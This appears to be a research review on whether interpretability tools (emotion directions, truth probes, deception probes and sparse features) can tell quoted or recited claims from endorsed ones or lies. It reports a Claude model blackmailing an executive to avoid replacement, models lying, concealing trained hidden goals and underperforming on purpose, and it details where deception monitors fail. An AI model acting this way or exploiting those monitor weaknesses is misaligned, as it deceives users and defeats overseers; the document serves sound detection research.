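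Steering supports this interpretation. Adding a present-speaker direction while Claude answered "Hi, Claude" made it express the emotion itself. Adding the direction for an angry other speaker made it apologize, and adding the direction for a frightened other speaker made it offer reassurance. The direction for an angry other speaker also overlapped somewhat with the present-speaker directions for "sorry" and "guilty", with cosine similarities of about 0.35 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

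An other-speaker direction therefore seems to include how one might react to the other person's emotion. If approval works similarly, a direction for "the other speaker approves of poisoning" might include some of the present speaker's dismay. This would help a detector more when a critic argues with the commander than when a historian reports the commander's approval without reacting to it.

### Emotions inside one speaker's turn

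In these conversations, labels show where each speaker's turn begins. No label marks the historian's quotation of the commander, because it occurs within the historian's own turn. We would need to know whether the present-speaker direction stays with the historian during the quotation or switches to the commander.

The evidence suggests that an approval direction would switch to a character's attitude when the model writes that character. The directions from the original stories resemble the present-speaker directions, even though many of the stories have a third-person narrator who doesn't share the character's emotion. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, explains that when Claude writes a story, the directions temporarily follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's afterwards. In one example, the "guilty"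 direction was active throughout a monologue Claude wrote for a fictional AI that had started to pursue its own goals. An approval direction that behaved this way would be a voice feature.

Sometimes the emotion a direction represents doesn't belong to anyone in the text. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in later layers on the user's cheerful words. They attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation. Similarly, a feature that fires on the commander's boast about the well might reflect how alarming the boast is rather than how the commander feels.

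The model can keep two people's emotions apart within a single passage. In 16 passages, two people had different emotions, and a later sentence mentioned both people again. When "her" referred to a calm friend, for example, activation along the "calm" direction was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while activation along the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had apparently retrieved the friend's emotion.

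Linking a person to an emotion solves part of the binding problem, but to represent that the commander endorses the poisoning, the model must link a person, an attitude and a claim. The direction for "angry" doesn't record what the person is angry about, and a similar direction for "approving" wouldn't show whether the commander approves of the poisoning or of something else.

Emotions also differ from commitments. The commander can defend the poisoning calmly or while feeling guilty about it, and a critic can be just as calm. If the town council shows that the poisoning was wrong, it can ask the commander to withdraw the claim, which the commander can do without a change of mood. The study does raise the possibility that a model represents the attitudes of the present speaker and of others along different directions. The two-by-two experiment could test this for approval without assuming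 that approval has the same geometry as anger. Each speaker could be randomly assigned to approve or disapprove of the poisoning, and could sometimes quote the other word for word.

### From desperation to blackmail

The emotion directions also affect what the model does. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, while adding the same amount of "calm" reduced it to 0%. The released version of the model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

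The "desperate" direction was active before the model did anything wrong, when it read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep the affair secret. It was active again as the model planned the blackmail. This overlap is a practical problem because Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion directions for early warnings of bad behaviour. Monitoring only the text that the model writes would exclude the executive's email, but it would still trigger an alarm when the model wrote a desperate character's lines in a story.

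### The search for a lasting record

Emotions usually last longer than the sentences that express them. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token, including when the character was talking about something else. They trained a probe on texts with a preamble stating what the character felt. The probe had to identify the emotion from the model's vectors on that character's words, choosing among 15 options, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

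| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses somebody else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers distrust these figures, although they look like strong evidence for a lasting record. When they ran the probe on ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training texts.

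The low score for neutral topics points to one such peculiarity. In the other four conditions, a model wrote the character's words after receiving instructions about the emotion, so the wording could have contained hints of it. The neutral conversations already existed, and only the preamble was new. Accuracy on them was still well above chance, perhaps because the model could attend to the preamble.

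Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that if a lasting record exists, it is either too complicated for a simple probe to detect or stored at earlier tokens. A model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens while processing a later one, so it would not need to encode "Cameron is desperate" again at every word Cameron says.

In a related search for representations of hidden emotions, researchers computed directions from dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another. The "hidden anger" direction was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations that would make most people angry. Steering with the "hidden sadness" direction made a grieving character insist that he was fine. The researchers concluded that these directions represent the deflection of an emotion, not the hidden emotion itself. The directions had little overlap with the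 ordinary emotion directions, and steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail. The model can thus represent a mismatch between what a situation suggests and what a speaker displays. Detecting insincere endorsement would require a similar representation, but the commander's insincerity concerns a belief, and he may show no sign of it.

### Looking up who believes what

Research on beliefs gives some support to both views of the record. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) tested whether simple classifiers could detect, from a model's activations, the beliefs of a story's protagonist and those of an all-knowing observer. They could detect both, though accuracy varied between models and tasks, and the observer's beliefs were generally easier to detect. Since an all-knowing observer believes only what is true, a classifier may detect the facts of a story more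 easily than a character's mistake about them.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model retrieves a character's belief. In the stories it uses, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without seeing what the other does. The model gives characters, objects and states internal tags that record their order, such as "first character" or "second object". When asked what a character believes about an object, the model uses these tags to find the matching state and then retrieves the word for it. If one character can see the other, the model also retrieves information about the observed character and uses it to update the observer's beliefs.

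These tags would be easy to misread. Someone who found a feature for "second character" might label it as a feature for the order of names. That label would correctly describe what activates the feature, but the same tag could also help the model work out who believes what. In the historian's text, the model might store the commander's approval with such a tag and use that information only when a later word depends on who approved. No single feature at "right" would then need to mean "the commander approves", and reading the features at that word wouldn't show how the model answered a question about him.

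### "I believe" and "they believe"

Models also respond differently to a belief depending on who holds it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong opinion about the answer. The opinion came either from the user ("I believe...") or from a third person with the same credentials ("they believe..."). The models went along with the user more often, by 13.6% on average.

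*BASIL* (2025) made a similar comparison but controlled for the fact that anyone's opinion can be informative. In a small test on Llama 3.2 3B, it separated the effect of a third party's opinion on the model's predictions from the additional effect of the opinion being the user's. With the wording "thinks", the third party's opinion had an effect of −0.11, and attributing the opinion to the user added 0.59. With "is pretty sure", the figures were 0.25 and 0.86. The model's predictions therefore depended more on whose opinion it was than on the fact that somebody held it.

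*When Truth Is Overridden* found that first-person and third-person prompts formed separate groups in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The average vectors for an expert "I" and an expert "they" were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. This resembles the gap between present-speaker and other-speaker emotions, but it is weaker evidence. The researchers measured the similarity after reducing the vectors to the main ways in which the prompts differed, which can make a modest difference look large. The model may also have been representing only the words "I" and "they".

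Quoted sentences could help show whether a model tracks the pronoun or the person who holds the belief. "I believe poisoning the well was right" and "The commander wrote, 'I believe poisoning the well was right'" both use "I", but the belief belongs to different people. If the vectors for these two sentences grouped together, the model would be tracking the pronoun. If the quoted version grouped instead with "He believes poisoning the well was right", the model would be tracking whose belief it is.

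### Truth directions and embedded claims

Another approach is to look for a direction that marks claims as true. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported finding such directions by training probes on simple true and false statements. If a model treats the claims it endorses as true, a truth direction might show what it endorses. But the direction would first have to work for claims inside larger sentences.

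Negation is the best-studied case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. From the fourth layer on, the probes separated true plain statements from false ones almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they got the negated statements almost exactly backwards. Such a probe would label "Paris is not in Japan" false, as if the "not" were missing. In the middle layers, the probes classified both kinds of statement well.

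Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar change with emotions. At the emotion word, early layers responded about equally whether or not the user was feeling the emotion. By the late layers, the response to the negated emotion dropped to almost zero. A researcher who read only the early layers would therefore mistake a denial of the emotion for an expression of it.

The probes' success also depends on the model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier given only the wording of each statement. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier was wrong every time, presumably because it had learned patterns, such as a large number coming first, that are reversed in the second set. The probe scored 0.07 on a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on a 70-billion-parameter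 model, where 0.5 is chance. This fits the hypothesis in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that whether a probe generalizes across negation depends more on the model than on the probe.

The probes did much better on Spanish–English translations. After training on both kinds of number comparison, they scored 0.97, while the wording classifier scored 0.49. So they had learned more than wording, even though a reversal could still make them fail. An endorsement probe would need the same comparison with a classifier given only the wording.

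A probe that handles negation perfectly might still fail on quotation, because negation changes a claim's content, while quotation changes its force, meaning whether the speaker asserts it. The late drop in the emotion directions under negation isn't evidence for cancelled force either, since a person who says "I'm not angry" is making a full assertion.

Conditionals raise a different problem, because the second clause depends on a supposition. The closest evidence comes from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which used premises stated as fact rather than suppositions. It placed supporting or contradicting premises before a statement. The premises moved the statement along the truth direction, as they should, and moving a premise along that direction partly moved the statement that depended on it. Irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect.

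There seems to be no published test of truth directions on claims that follow "The commander wrote that". A direction that tracked truth should give the same reading with or without those words, because attributing a claim to someone doesn't change whether it is true. The reading would then show whether the model represents the commander's claim as true, not whether the historian endorses it.

### True for whom

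In practice, readings along truth directions change with what others say. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study in which one model's assertion shifted another model's representation of whether a claim was true. *Not One Belief* also trained a probe on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B and kept the probe fixed while the user replied. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model ended up keeping.

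Role-play can reverse the truth direction. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The truth direction stayed roughly the same for general facts, but it flipped for questions about the subject of the conversation, so that the factual answers appeared as false. On those questions, the direction seems to have reflected what was true for the character.

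Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less change. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and tested it on claims that are false by current knowledge. Darwin would have accepted some of them, such as that the aether transmits light waves, and rejected others. With only a prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time, but its truth representation hardly changed. The results may differ because the two studies used different tests and because the chakra conversation established its own version of the facts over many turns.

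A second probe was 95.2% accurate at distinguishing claims a character would have accepted from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the model represents "Darwin would agree" separately from "this is true", as we would want from a model that can report views without sharing them.

But the probe may have learned something simpler, such as whether scientists once believed the claim. That would separate the two sets without any reference to Darwin, because the accepted claims were mostly respectable theories that scientists later abandoned, while the rejected ones included invented events and myths already debunked. A better test would keep the claim fixed and change the character. For example, an ancient Athenian would probably have accepted that the sun orbits the earth, but Darwin would not.

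Sturgeon and colleagues also looked at models with further training, using a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They checked whether each model would defend a false claim when someone challenged it:

| Training | Rise in truth score | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
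| Bad advice that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The first two rows concern beliefs from the character's era. In the last row, the rise covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, while the defence rate covers a wider range of false claims. Intensive character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but changed its truth representation less than half as much. A model can therefore be willing to defend a claim without representing it as true to the same degree, though both are part of what we ordinarily mean by endorsement.

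The rise in the probe's score for praise of atrocities is the closest of these results to an internal sign of endorsing wrongdoing. The researchers caution that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and a model that has learned to produce vicious text might assign such praise a higher probability without representing it as true. They also presented the statements on their own, both before and after training, so the comparison doesn't show how the score would change if a historian were quoting one of them.

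## Whether detectors tell a recited falsehood from a lie

If a model tracks which claims belong to whom, a lie detector could use that information. It could instead respond to false statements, dishonest characters or talk of deceit, all of which are common in examples of lying. An example of an actor rehearsing a liar's line helps to separate these possibilities, because the actor says the same words as the liar without deceiving anybody.

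### Replies to hateful and false posts

An early test of this kind examined classifiers that read only the text. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied posts that answer hateful or misleading claims and often repeat them. One such reply says it is inaccurate to call a Covid vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". The researchers collected 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply. The longest run of words shared by each pair averaged 3.4 words.

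They then asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified 20.0% of the hate-speech mentions and 23.4% of the misinformation mentions as uses, but made the opposite mistake only about 4% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo misclassified 7% and 8% of the mentions as uses, but it misclassified half of the misinformation posts as mentions.

The confusion seems to have led to wrongful flagging. When the task was simply to detect hate speech or misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of the replies to hateful posts and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the mentions that it had mistaken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognized as mentions. A confusing reply might simply trip the model up twice, so this doesn't prove that one error caused the other. But the errors became less frequent when the researchers explained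 the distinction in the prompt. (An older classifier built to detect fake news did far worse than GPT-4, flagging 98% of the replies to misinformation.)

These figures are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced GPT-4. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' worksheet test did distinguish reading a sentence aloud from asserting it, but the test sentences were about side gates, not vaccines or religious minorities.

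Even people can find use and mention hard to separate. Gligorić and colleagues count one post as a use. It reports that a South African chief justice called Covid vaccines a plot to alter DNA, then describes such ideas as delusions. The writer seems to be mentioning the claim to reject it, but a model that labeled the post a mention would have been marked wrong.

The replies are also easy to recognize as mentions in one respect, because they disagree with what they repeat. A classifier could do well by looking for disagreement, and the researchers found that errors depended partly on how strongly a reply expressed its stance. Such a classifier would find no disagreement to detect when a historian quotes the commander without comment.

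### Rehearsing a lie

Detectors that read a model's activations might do better, since they could detect what the model has inferred about the speaker. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For the first, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person and gave it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". The words were the same under both instructions and stopped before the statement became true or false, so the probe had to learn from the instruction's effect on the activations. The second probe was trained on scenes in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The first probe had an AUROC above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, at detecting concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on tests.

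Gupta, Nutter and colleagues stress-tested both probes in *Position*, a 2026 paper on standards of evidence with the same short title as the earlier one on sparse autoencoders. Every response in the tests was honest in the sense that the model was openly following an instruction and not trying to fool the user. In the recital test, the model is an actor playing a student with a fabricated excuse. The prompt supplies the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" with an instruction to recite it naturally, and the model does.

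| What the model does | Responses flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Recites a deceptive line in a rehearsal | 87–100% by both probes |
| Completes a fact sarcastically | 87–100% by both probes |
| Plays a game of "Wrong Answers Only" | 87–100% by both probes |
| Translates a deceptive answer into Spanish | Under 36% by both probes |
| Paraphrases a deceptive answer | Under 36% by both probes |
| Completes a fact as an alien visitor | Under 36% by both probes |
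| Completes a fact as a medieval peasant | 4% by the first probe, 96% by the second |

The recital result is the most damaging because a probe that flags nearly every rehearsed lie can't be relying on an intention to deceive the user. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes may be responding to role-play, false information, or simply text related to deception.

The lower rates for translation and paraphrase may not mean that the probes distinguish passing on somebody else's words from lying, because the probes average their scores over every token of a response. In the published example of a recital, the response contains only the recited line. In the examples of translation and paraphrase, the model adds remarks, such as a note that the new version keeps the original meaning. These honest remarks could lower the average even if the probe scores the translated lie just as high as the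 recited one. Scoring only the translated sentences would show whether the probes respond differently to translation and recital.

An even simpler explanation for the alien's low rate may be that its statements are true. In the one example the paper prints, the alien says that the largest country on Earth is Russia, while the peasant in the corresponding example says that the human eye can see evil spirits. If these examples are typical, the second probe may fire only when there is both a character and a falsehood, while the first can avoid firing on a falsehood that the character would sincerely believe. That ability would be useful, though it didn't help the first probe with the actor.

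The tests include no real lies. Real lies might score even higher than recitals, in which case a stricter threshold could separate the two. Gupta and colleagues also warn against generalizing from these two probes to other training data or other models.

### Intent or pretence

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) offer a rival interpretation of the first probe. They trained 2,000 probes of the same type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts the model stated, the layer and the choice of tokens, and calculated how much each choice contributed to differences in performance. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation and the facts for 2.5%. In a similar experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes capture an intent to deceive and not the content of what the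 model says.

The figures do count against the idea that these probes detect particular facts. But besides changing the model's intent, "pretend you are a deceptive person" gives it a character to play and makes a false statement more likely to follow. These effects would be the same whether the facts were about whales or history, so a probe that had learned to recognize a dishonest voice would produce the same pattern. An actor rehearsing a liar's line uses that voice without intending to deceive, and the recital test suggests that the voice is enough to trigger the probe.

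Natarajan and colleagues also observed that the probe with the default instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, and they concede that the probe may not be detecting strategic deception. They give no rate for these false alarms, so we can't compare them with the recitals.

In another of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to deal with them promptly. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe treats telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe may also be responding to the role itself, since we would expect someone in that role to lie.

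More specific instructions helped. The researchers wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception from a published list, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies. The probe based on overt lies classified the Boeing answer correctly. On one part of the MASK benchmark, where pressure from a role leads the model to contradict known facts, the default probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe based on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

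Choosing the best of the 16 probes for each of ten test sets raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but this required knowing the answers in advance. In a fairer test, the researchers generated examples of each type of deception and checked whether the matching probe worked best. That probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the default probe in 12.

Some evidence suggests that these probes respond to more than pretence. The researchers also trained control probes on jokes, ignorance, role-play and other behaviour that isn't deceptive. The control probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes, which we wouldn't expect if all the probes had only learned to recognize role-play.

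### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results, which they attribute to larger probes and far more varied training data. Because real deception is hard to label, they train their probes to detect known falsehoods. Their dataset contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end in a falsehood. Nearly all the false answers in the training examples contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact.

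Most of the conversations end with a follow-up question. The assistant first gives a true or false answer, the user asks something like whether it responded truthfully, and the assistant replies honestly or dishonestly. All four combinations occur. About a third of the follow-up answers use fixed text. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so a probe can't classify it from the sentence alone. The researchers also matched honest and dishonest examples on length and number of messages.

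They tested the probes on agents that could use tools. In SHADE-Arena, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and in some runs the agent also has secret instructions to carry out a harmful or unwanted side task. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They recorded how much higher the probe's deception score was for the answer "No" than for "Yes".

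The best probe scored 98.7% on this test, while the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text scored 97.7%. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was wider when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless steps to raise an alarm. Under that limit, in runs by the largest Qwen model, one of the probes detected steps after the sabotage began at a rate 25 to 28 percentage points higher than a monitor based on another large model, Kimi K3.

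In the *Among Us* experiments, each impostor's prompt stated that the player was an impostor, so a probe might have reacted merely to that statement. The side-task runs address this worry. Their secret instructions are present from the start, but the agent may spend many steps on the ordinary task before acting on them, and Hollinsworth and colleagues count those early steps as harmless. A probe that reacted merely to the secret instructions would flag these steps and score lower. But the overall score also includes harmless steps from runs with no secret instructions, so it doesn't show how well the probe does on the early steps alone.

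### The same denial from two models

The researchers also tested lies that nobody could detect by reading the conversation. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with a score of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This test compares the same words from different models, and training changes a model's activations in ways that have nothing to do with lying. A second test compared answers from the same model. The researchers asked each of eight models about its hidden goal and about goals it lacked, and the model denied having any of them. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The probes' score on that model rose to 93% once the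 conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so the model may not have been aware of the goal before that.

A simple alternative did about as well as the probe. The researchers measured how likely the model was to admit that it hadn't been truthful, compared with denying it. Across the eight models, the median score was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe, so the information the probe used was largely available from the probability of an admission.

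One of the eight models was trained for the study. If its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character who talks to free users "believes" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe detects what the speaking character believes. In the rehearsal test, the student knows that the fabricated excuse is false, so the probe might flag the line even though the actor isn't deceiving anyone.

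### Whether the controls include quotation

None of the study's main tests asks a model to quote or recite a falsehood. But the training data does contain mentions, and the labelling rules sensibly count an assistant as truthful if it accurately reports what somebody claimed, even if the claim is false. In one conversation, an assistant says that the Mughal emperor Akbar built India's first railway. When the user objects, the assistant repeats the claim to admit that it made it up, and this last message is labelled "no falsehood". In another, the user asks only whether the assistant's previous answer mentioned a certain name, and the assistant correctly says yes.

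A quotation can itself be a lie, so the rules assign the label "falsehood" when an assistant puts words in quotation marks that do not appear in the source. Similarly, a historian who invented the commander's letter would be lying about the letter, whatever the truth about the well.

Training a probe on such examples may teach it to distinguish repeating a false claim from asserting it, but the labelling rule alone doesn't show that it has learned to. The confession about Akbar is also easier to classify than the historian's quotation, because the assistant says outright that the claim was invented.

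The new probes could easily be tested on the rehearsal. After the model recites the excuse, the researcher would ask whether it had done anything the user didn't request. The honest answer is no, and a good probe should classify that answer as honest. Asking "Did you respond truthfully?" would be less helpful, since an actor could reasonably answer either way. For a fair comparison, the test should also include a student who gives the same excuse to a real teacher.

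Even a probe that passed this test would detect lies, not endorsement, and would miss a commander who sincerely approves of the poisoning.

### Features labelled "deception"

A sparse autoencoder feature's label can mention deception and still be a poor guide to what the feature does when a model lies. To test this, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler in *The Secret Agenda*. Their prompt places a model near the end of a game, where it secretly leads the Fascist team and the other players demand to know its side. The game has a law against lying, but nobody enforces it, and an honest answer will probably lose the model the game.

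All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, so the results are weak evidence of how often any particular model lies. Models still lied when the researchers gave the teams non-political names, such as Snails and Slugs.

They then looked at published features for one of Google's Gemma models. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

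The topic reading explains part of this. Someone who says "I am a Snail" is not talking about deception, so we wouldn't expect a feature for that topic to fire on the lie. But the prompt mentions a law against lying, and we might expect a general deception feature to fire at least there. Some labels may have been wrong, or the features may have been much narrower than their labels implied.

Steering did no better when DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B. The model still claimed to be a Snail. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself could work. We would expect this contrast if the deception features were also topic features. Turning them down might stop a model from discussing deceit, but a model can lie without discussing deceit.

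Another possible explanation for the inactive features is that the model did not represent its answer as deceptive. Bluffing is part of the game, and the model may have treated the whole exchange as play. If so, the researchers were wrong to expect the features to activate. The same features were also inactive in some examples of insider trading, where this explanation is weaker, though a model can treat a trading scenario as fiction too.

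DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its responses according to whether it made the illegal trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. For each feature they calculated

$$\left|\,\bar{a}_{\text{trade}} - \bar{a}_{\text{refuse}}\,\right|$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the feature's average activation in each group, and picked out the features with the largest differences. Plots of the activations showed the two groups clearly separated, both for autoencoder features from an 8-billion-parameter model and for those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

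It is less clear that these features relate to deception. The labels the researchers looked up for the smaller model's top features include "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". Such features would also separate the two groups if one contained more text about placing orders. A legal trade with the same company names and quantities would be a good control. The researchers also compared about 65,000 features on only 149 prompts, so some large differences could have arisen by chance, and the separation needs to be checked on new prompts.

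### Sparse features against ordinary activations

A detector can also combine many features and let a classifier decide how much weight each should have. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared this approach with probes on the model's ordinary activations, which researchers call dense because most of the numbers are not zero. They used the same layer of the same model, Gemma 2 27B, and the same 1,000 training examples. An autoencoder turned each vector into 131,072 sparse features. These are the AUROC scores of the simplest classifier on four kinds of lie:

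| Lie | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Sparse features worked about as well as ordinary activations, but neither worked well. Only the first row is clearly above chance. More complicated classifiers didn't change the results much.

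The model's activations contained more information than these classifiers used. When Moustafa and colleagues trained classifiers on half of a test set and tested them on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question, the scores rose to between 0.61 and 0.92. Sparse features again did about as well as dense ones. So the autoencoder kept most of the relevant information, but nothing in it marked lying in a way that generalized from one kind of lie to another.

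In another model, Mistral Small, scores for the last kind of lie fell as low as 0.12, meaning the detectors were nearly always wrong about which of two answers was the lie. The training examples were mostly direct misstatements, whereas this lie is a modest-sounding denial like "I don't know how to do that". The detectors may have learned to associate confident claims with lying and modest ones with honesty.

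These results look much worse than those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, but the comparison isn't fair because their study had about 150 times as many training examples, some from the same benchmark Moustafa and colleagues used for testing. Its probes were still improving as the researchers added data, so more varied examples might help sparse features as well. Neither study shows whether the resulting detector would flag a quoted lie.

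### How many alarms would be false

Mentions matter so much in practice because they are usually more common than the acts they describe. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 passages, 100 endorse wrongdoing, 1,000 mention it without endorsing it, and 8,900 do neither. A detector flags 95% of the endorsements, 20% of the mentions and none of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 200 false ones, so only 32% of its alarms are correct. As with the fraud messages, the false positive rate looks low, at about 2%, even though most of the alarms are false.

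The outcome depends heavily on how the detector treats mentions:

| Mentions flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 49% |
| 20% | 200 | 32% |
| 87% | 870 | 10% |

The last row uses the lower end of the range for recitals in Gupta and colleagues' stress tests.

AUROC can hide the problem even more thoroughly. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen endorsement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless passage, with ties counting as half. Consider a detector that can't distinguish endorsements from mentions at all, but gives both higher scores than everything else. Its AUROC on these passages would be

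$$\frac{8{,}900 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000}{9{,}900} \approx 0.95$$

A pure topic detector could therefore get a score that most researchers would be happy to publish. To show that it detects only topic, they would have to report its score on endorsements and mentions alone, which would be 0.5.

Monitoring an agent at every step makes a false alarm more likely over the whole run. If a probe flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, an honest run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Errors on neighbouring steps are probably related, which would lower the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that long runs in BashArena produced false positives unless the follow-up question was specifically about a hidden side task, and they expect false alarms to be a challenge in real use.

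To reduce false alarms, a second model could check whether each flagged passage uses or mentions the offending claim. Even with GPT-4's error rates on hate speech, it would dismiss 160 of the 200 false alarms in the example and about 4 of the 95 true ones, raising the share of correct alarms from 32% to about 69%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the second model is more likely to misclassify passages that the first detector misclassified.
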